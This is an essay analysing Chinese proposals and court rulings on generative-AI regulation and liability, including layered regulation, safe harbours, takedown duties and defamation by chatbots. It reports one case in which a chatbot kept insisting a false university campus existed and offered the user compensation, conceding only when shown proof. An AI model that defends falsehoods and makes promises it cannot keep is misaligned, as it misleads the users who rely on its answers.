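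Zhang Linghan (2023), writing in the Chinese law journal 现代法学, divides the industry into base models, professional models adapted to particular fields, and the services people use. Zhang would treat base models as infrastructure and regulate them mainly to encourage development. Professional models would be subject to graded rules but have some protection from liability. For services, regulators would respond quickly to problems but tolerate reasonable mistakes.

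Chen's scheme grades data, users and providers, but it does not account for a provider's place in the supply chain. Suppose a start-up builds a legal advice service on a large company's model. Grading by company size would focus regulators on the model's developer, even if the danger came from how the start-up used the model. The Interim Measures do not separate the two either. Zou and Zhang point out that base-model developers and companies offering applications both count as service providers. To address this gap, Zou and Zhang propose giving base-model developers more room to experiment and supervising applications more closely.

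The drawback is that a flaw in a base model can spread to every service that relies on it, and the companies running those services may be unable to fix it. The EU took the opposite approach and added stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. A regulator can use the layers to see where to look, but still has to decide which layer deserves the strictest rules.

Any graded regulation also has a timing problem. *何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境* (2025) applies the Collingridge dilemma to generative AI. The dilemma is that regulators at first know too little about a technology's harms to control it well, and by the time they know more, the technology is hard to change. The article criticises existing approaches, including those organised around specific risks, because regulation moves more slowly than the technology and familiar tools don't help regulators foresee new dangers.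 It proposes clearer duties, room for experiments and mistakes, wider participation, and oversight.

Recent history supports the criticism. China issued rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and by the following April had drafted new ones for generative AI. EU legislators had to add a new category to the AI Act before adopting it because of the rise of generative AI. Chen's sandbox and gradual legislation would help regulators learn, but his wish to wait for "sufficient evidence" leaves him on one side of the dilemma. He also wants timely action against large-scale or irreversible harm, but gives no rule for choosing between waiting and acting.

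### Are foreign approaches converging?

Chen thinks the EU burdens companies too heavily, but he also objects that the AI Act would let providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance with too little outside control. The Act sorts uses into four levels, from unacceptable to minimal risk. Chen leaves out the EU's support for innovation, although the Act provides for regulatory sandboxes much like the ones he wants for China.

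Chen sees the EU as strict and the United States as permissive, but thinks their approaches are gradually converging. He notes that the United States was proposing specific bills and the EU was paying more attention to AI's development.

This looked right for a while. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report to the government, and a Japanese government panel saw this requirement as common ground with the EU. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the following month Kawashima concluded that American and European positions were moving further apart.

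The EU and US approaches moved closer again in 2026. An EU amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The US government became more interventionist. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order issued that month disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

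Chen's prediction looks better now than it did in early 2025, at least on how strict the EU and the US are. They still regulate different things. The EU has postponed, but not repealed, duties that concern uses such as recruitment, whereas the American intervention targeted particular models. Britain now has an AI Security Institute that tests advanced models, but testing alone does not provide the clear rules that Chen found missing there.

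Kawashima places China between the EU and the United States. Its binding rules, grading and labels resemble the EU's, while its priority on development is closer to the American approach. But Kawashima expects China to grade risk mainly by the threat to Communist Party rule and social stability, whereas the EU gives more weight to human rights. Two countries could therefore both adopt "risk-based" regulation and grade the same chatbot differently.

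### Chinese rules since 2023

China has gone furthest on labelling, which Chen's preprint doesn't discuss even though Article 12 of the Interim Measures already required it. The rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on content that people might mistake for human work, and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for these labels. Users can act on this information without understanding the model, but the labels indicate only where content came from, not whether it is true.

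The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a separate article on AI. Under this article, the state is to support research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. The article puts Chen's balance between development and security into national law, but it contains no risk grades or detailed duties for providers.

Official grading has developed mainly through guidance. A national standards committee issued the first *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. It separated risks in the technology from risks in its use and matched them with technical measures. A second version in September 2025 set out principles for grading risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. These are better criteria than company size alone, though the framework is not binding.

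China has been slower to adopt a general AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and groups of scholars published competing drafts, but Kawashima found no official draft as of February 2025. The 2025 plan referred only to legislation for AI's healthy development. In 2026 Wang Yi was still calling for a dedicated law whose principles would include grading by risk and rules suited to each setting.

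## Who does he think should answer when generative AI causes harm?

Review before release can make harm rarer, but chatbots will still defame or mislead some people, who will need to know whom to sue. Chen thinks AI makes this unusually hard to work out. Designers, producers, distributors and users may all have contributed to an output, and because the model is a black box, even experts struggle to show what caused it. Chen also doubts that courts can rely on the data a company gives them, since its designers may have a motive to blame the machine. He calls this "man-machine collusion".

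The 2024 paper calls the hardest version of the problem the "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias described in 2004. A system that keeps learning can do things that neither its designer nor its operator could have foreseen. Blame normally requires some control over the outcome, so nobody seems to deserve it. The paper argues that people still make choices when they design and deploy an algorithm, and that courts can look for fault in those choices.

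Under fault liability, a company pays only if it failed to take the precautions the law requires (its duty of care). Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Strict liability would close Matthias's gap, because victims would not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the harm. Chen rejects it for providers that met their duty of care, because he fears it would hold back the technology and its commercial use.

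### Provider or user?

Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, so a company answers for its chatbot's output much as a news site answers for its own articles. If personal information is involved, the provider also has the duties of a personal information processor.

Chen accepts treating the provider as the producer of AI output where the provider is responsible for the whole process, including the data and the algorithm. But he thinks a user who "deliberately induces" false, illegal or infringing output should count as its producer instead. This exception, which Article 9 does not contain, is sensible, but Chen gives no test for distinguishing deliberate inducement from a loaded question. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how long a neighbour spent in prison may have heard a rumour and not be trying to induce a false answer.

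### Bottom lines and ordinary infringement

Chen argues that what counts as due care depends on the content. His examples of output that crosses a legal bottom line are racial discrimination, cult propaganda and violations of the "four basic principles", a political doctrine that includes the leadership of the Communist Party. He holds providers directly liable for such content and allows them no excuse, because he believes companies can control it despite the technical difficulties.

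That is optimistic about discrimination, because Hofmann and colleagues found hidden dialect prejudice that had survived training on human feedback. If a provider is liable even for bias it could not have detected, Chen has in effect reintroduced strict liability.

Chen wants AI providers to have a safe harbour for ordinary infringement, like the one for online platforms. Platforms aren't liable for a user's post if they remove it promptly once notified. He argues that if platforms deserve this protection, AI providers do too, because their systems are even more autonomous.

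AI's greater autonomy is a reason against extending the safe harbour to its providers. A platform can reasonably escape liability for a post because somebody else wrote it, and the victim can sue that person. When a chatbot generates a false claim in answer to an innocent question, there is no other author. A safe harbour would then leave the victim with nobody to sue, at least until the provider has received a notice and ignored it.

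Chen adapts the takedown procedure to chatbots. The provider deletes the answer from its own systems and tells the user to delete any copy. It may restore the answer if the user objects or if it decides for itself that the answer infringes nobody's rights. If the answer turns out to be infringing, a provider that kept it deleted is not liable, but a provider that restored it is, as is a user who refused to delete their copy.

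Since the model can generate the claim again, Chen adds a second remedy, which is for the provider to promise that the claim won't reappear. He cites an American law journal article about defamation in Google's autocomplete suggestions. A promise about the "same" content covers the original claim, while a promise about "similar" content also covers variations on it. Chen would require both for high-risk content. For ordinary infringement, he would require a promise only from a provider that is already liable, and it would cover only the "same" content because "similar" is too vague and too expensive to check. He would extend the promise as checking gets cheaper. He doesn't define "same" or "similar", or say whether "high-risk" content means content that crosses a bottom line.

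### An invented conviction

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells someone that a particular dentist has been convicted of fraud. The error is serious, but it doesn't resemble any of Chen's bottom-line examples, so it probably counts as ordinary infringement.

| What happens | Result under Chen's rules |
|---|---|
| A patient asks a neutral question, and the dentist has not complained | Nobody is liable |
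| A user manipulates the chatbot into making the claim | The user is liable as its producer |
| The dentist complains, and the provider promptly deletes the answer and tells the user to do the same | The provider is not liable |
| The provider ignores the complaint, or deletes the answer and later restores it | The provider is liable and promises not to repeat the "same" claim |
| After that promise, the chatbot again reports a fraud conviction | The provider has broken its promise |
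| After that promise, the chatbot reports a prison term for cheating patients | This is arguably only "similar", so the promise may not cover it |
| The claim reappears after a takedown, but the provider never had to make a promise | The dentist has to complain again |

The last row shows the biggest weakness. Chen says explicitly that a provider who takes content down promises nothing about the future. Deleting one conversation does not change the model, so the next patient who asks may get the same answer, and the provider can stay in the safe harbour by deleting that conversation too.

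The dentist also has to find out about each answer. Chen partly concedes this problem when he notes that generated content does not stay on a public platform and is sometimes private between provider and user, but he takes this as a reason to ask less of providers. Each answer does reach only one person, but the dentist cannot search other people's chats and may never learn why patients have stopped coming.

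### A lawyer sues Baidu

Something very similar happened to Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing. According to Red Star News (2026), Li found in September 2024 that Baidu's search engine was suggesting queries that linked his name to a prison sentence. On 27 September he sent Baidu a lawyer's letter, and he also complained by email and hotline. Three days later, a search for the length of his sentence returned an AI answer that he was serving three years for causing an explosion, next to a photo of him in his lawyer's robes.

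Baidu's system had matched Li's photo to a criminal judgment against someone with the same name. But when asked about his release from prison, the same feature had correctly answered that there was no sign he had ever been imprisoned.

Baidu blamed the prompt, which had asked about a criminal sentence. Li replied that he had clicked on wording that Baidu recommended. Chen's exception for deliberate inducement would hardly help a company whose search suggestions lead users to the false answer.

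A district court held that Baidu was at fault and had damaged Li's reputation, because it had used AI to combine the text and the photo. It found nothing unlawful in the search suggestions. Li had asked for 150,000 yuan for lost work, as well as damages for distress. The court ordered only a written apology, given the early state of the technology and Baidu's later efforts to fix the problem (Legal Daily, 2026). The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) notes that the appeal court did not impose strict liability. Li had to seek compulsory enforcement of the apology, and in September 2026 Baidu was asking for a retrial.

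Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, said in Legal Daily that the safe harbour could not protect Baidu, because its AI had created a new falsehood instead of neutrally passing on information. Legal Daily also reports a proposal by Fang Huiying, Zhang Linghan (who wants to regulate AI by layer) and others to make companies check sensitive claims, such as those about crimes, against an authoritative database or several sources.

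This rule is better for the dentist than Chen's. A company can recognise that accusations of crime are dangerous output without knowing who will be accused, and the damage may be done by the time a victim complains. But the check would have to confirm both that a judgment exists and that it concerns the person named, because Baidu's answer linked to a criminal judgment about a different man.

Li's case also gives Chen a better reason to be wary of "similar" promises than the vagueness he mentions. When Red Star News asked Baidu's chatbot about Li in September 2026, the chatbot found no relevant information, though it answered questions about other lawyers. Li suspects that Baidu has blocked his name. Blocking it would be an easy way to stop every variation of a false claim, but it would also hide true information a lawyer's clients need and affect everyone else called Li Xiaoliang.

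### The Supreme People's Court's version

The Supreme People's Court's opinions of September 2026 are close to Chen's scheme. CCTV News (2026) reports that when AI output violates rights such as reputation or privacy, the provider is liable if it receives a notice and does not promptly take the necessary measures. Users who maliciously induce such output are liable too. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, explained that providers cannot predict every prompt or screen every answer in advance.

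But the court requires more of providers after a notice than Chen does. They have to stop generating the infringing content and, if a user induced it, block the relevant prompts. If the false conviction reappeared, the dentist could argue that the provider had never done what the first notice required. Judges will still have to decide how different a new answer must be before it needs a new notice.

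### The university campus that did not exist

Before the opinions appeared, the Hangzhou Internet Court had taken a different approach in what the press called China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination". According to a court report by Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026), a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university in June 2025 and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot still said the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. It acknowledged the mistake only after Liang showed it the university's own admissions information, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

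The court rejected the claim. An AI has no legal personality and so cannot make a promise, and nothing suggested that the company had used the chatbot to make one on its behalf. The court then applied ordinary fault liability under Article 1165 of the Civil Code. It reasoned that the chatbot was a service, not a product, and had no specific purpose or practical standard for inspecting its quality. It added that wrong information is not usually highly dangerous, that providers have limited control over outputs, and that strict liability could restrict the industry.

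The court divided the duty of care into three parts. Providers must strictly review content that the law prohibits, prominently warn users that answers may be wrong, and use the accuracy measures common in the industry. This company had displayed warnings and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, so the court found no fault. Liang also had no evidence of a loss, and the false answer had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. Neither side appealed.

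This supports Chen's preference for fault over strict liability, and even his separation of prohibited content from other content. Cheng Xiao of Tsinghua University, commenting on the case, interprets the first duty as an obligation of result, so the provider is at fault as soon as prohibited content appears. But for other content, the court examined what the company had done before any notice. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) adds that the court expects more from services in fields such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship.

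The Hangzhou approach is harder to apply to the dentist. A warning helps the user who reads it, and Liang could check the university's website, but the warning does little for someone outside the conversation. A court that treated the warning as enough care in a defamation case would let the provider pass the risk to someone who never agreed to it.

### Copyright and careless publishers

Providers have fared worse in copyright cases. On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found an AI service liable for images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Users could get pictures of the character by typing its name (Ma, Xu and Wu, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). Linklaters' *China* calls the ruling the country's first judgment on copyright infringement by AI output.

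In a Hangzhou case, users of a platform created and shared models for producing Ultraman pictures. According to Hogan Lovells, the court accepted that the platform had not directly created or distributed the images, but held it liable for contributing to the infringement because it had neglected its duty of care. The court rejected the safe harbour defence, and an appeal court upheld the verdict.

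Chen would class both cases as ordinary infringement and start with the safe harbour. But a company can foresee requests for a famous character far more easily than an error about an obscure lawyer. Dividing the cases by foreseeability would be fairer than using Chen's list of bottom lines, since companies would be expected to take precautions where they could.

Courts have held users responsible for publishing what a chatbot writes. In a Guangzhou case reported by the Yangcheng Evening News (2026), a blogger named Cao gave an AI tool a false 1,700-character document about an executive's alleged crimes and asked for a long article. After seven rounds, Cao published the result, which was more than 15,000 characters long. The court ordered an apology and compensation, partly because Cao's prompts had induced the falsehoods, which fits Chen's exception well.

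A user can also be liable without deliberately inducing the harmful output. The Beijing Internet Court (2026) held a user liable over a video about a livestreamer's death, although the prompt had only asked for a script encouraging people to look after their health. The user had published, without checking, the AI's claims that the streamer's team pushed him to keep working. In his scheme, Chen concentrates on who produced a statement and says little about people who carelessly spread it.

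### Who has to prove fault, and what does the victim get?

Chinese scholars have not agreed on a liability standard. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, a study of damages, Xu Wei (2026) finds support for fault, presumed fault, strict liability and different standards for different settings. Yao Zhiwei and Li Zhuolin (2023), like Chen, considered a safe harbour, along with information disclosure and responsibility for content, in *生成式人工智能内容风险的法律规制*. The scholars' draft AI law of 2024 extends liability to the developer of the model a provider uses, whom Chen leaves out when choosing between provider and user. That principle alone isn't enough for a judge to decide how to divide a loss between developer, provider and user.

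Presumed fault would deal with a problem that Chen raises and then drops. He warns that black boxes make causation hard to prove, but his liability rules do nothing to help the victim prove it. He even describes a proposed EU directive that would have let courts presume causation and order providers of high-risk AI to disclose information, without recommending either for China. (The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.)

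Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, proposes that when AI generates false personal information, a defendant that is a personal information processor should be presumed at fault unless it proves otherwise. Other defendants would face the ordinary rule. The proposal fits Article 9, which already gives providers the role of personal information processor. The dentist would not need to explain how the model works, because the provider would have to show what precautions it took. The victim would still have to prove causation, but in a defamation case that is often easier than proving fault, since a record of the chat shows what the chatbot told the user.

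The 2024 paper says that money cannot fully repair some harms and that courts should consider what is technically and economically feasible, but it also gives no way to calculate compensation. Xu Wei would keep awards low, because providers are usually only negligent and each answer reaches few people, and would normally allow nothing for distress. In Xu's view, the risk that a model will repeat a falsehood could justify compensation, depending on how likely that is.

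Xu also thinks apologies no longer suit these cases, although the Nanjing court had ordered one. Xu would instead have the provider send a correction to the users who saw the false claim, or publish it on a dedicated page. Chen's takedown notice is a request for a user to delete an answer, but a patient who has deleted it may still believe that the dentist is a fraudster. A correction addresses that belief, as long as the provider has kept enough chat records to know whom to tell.
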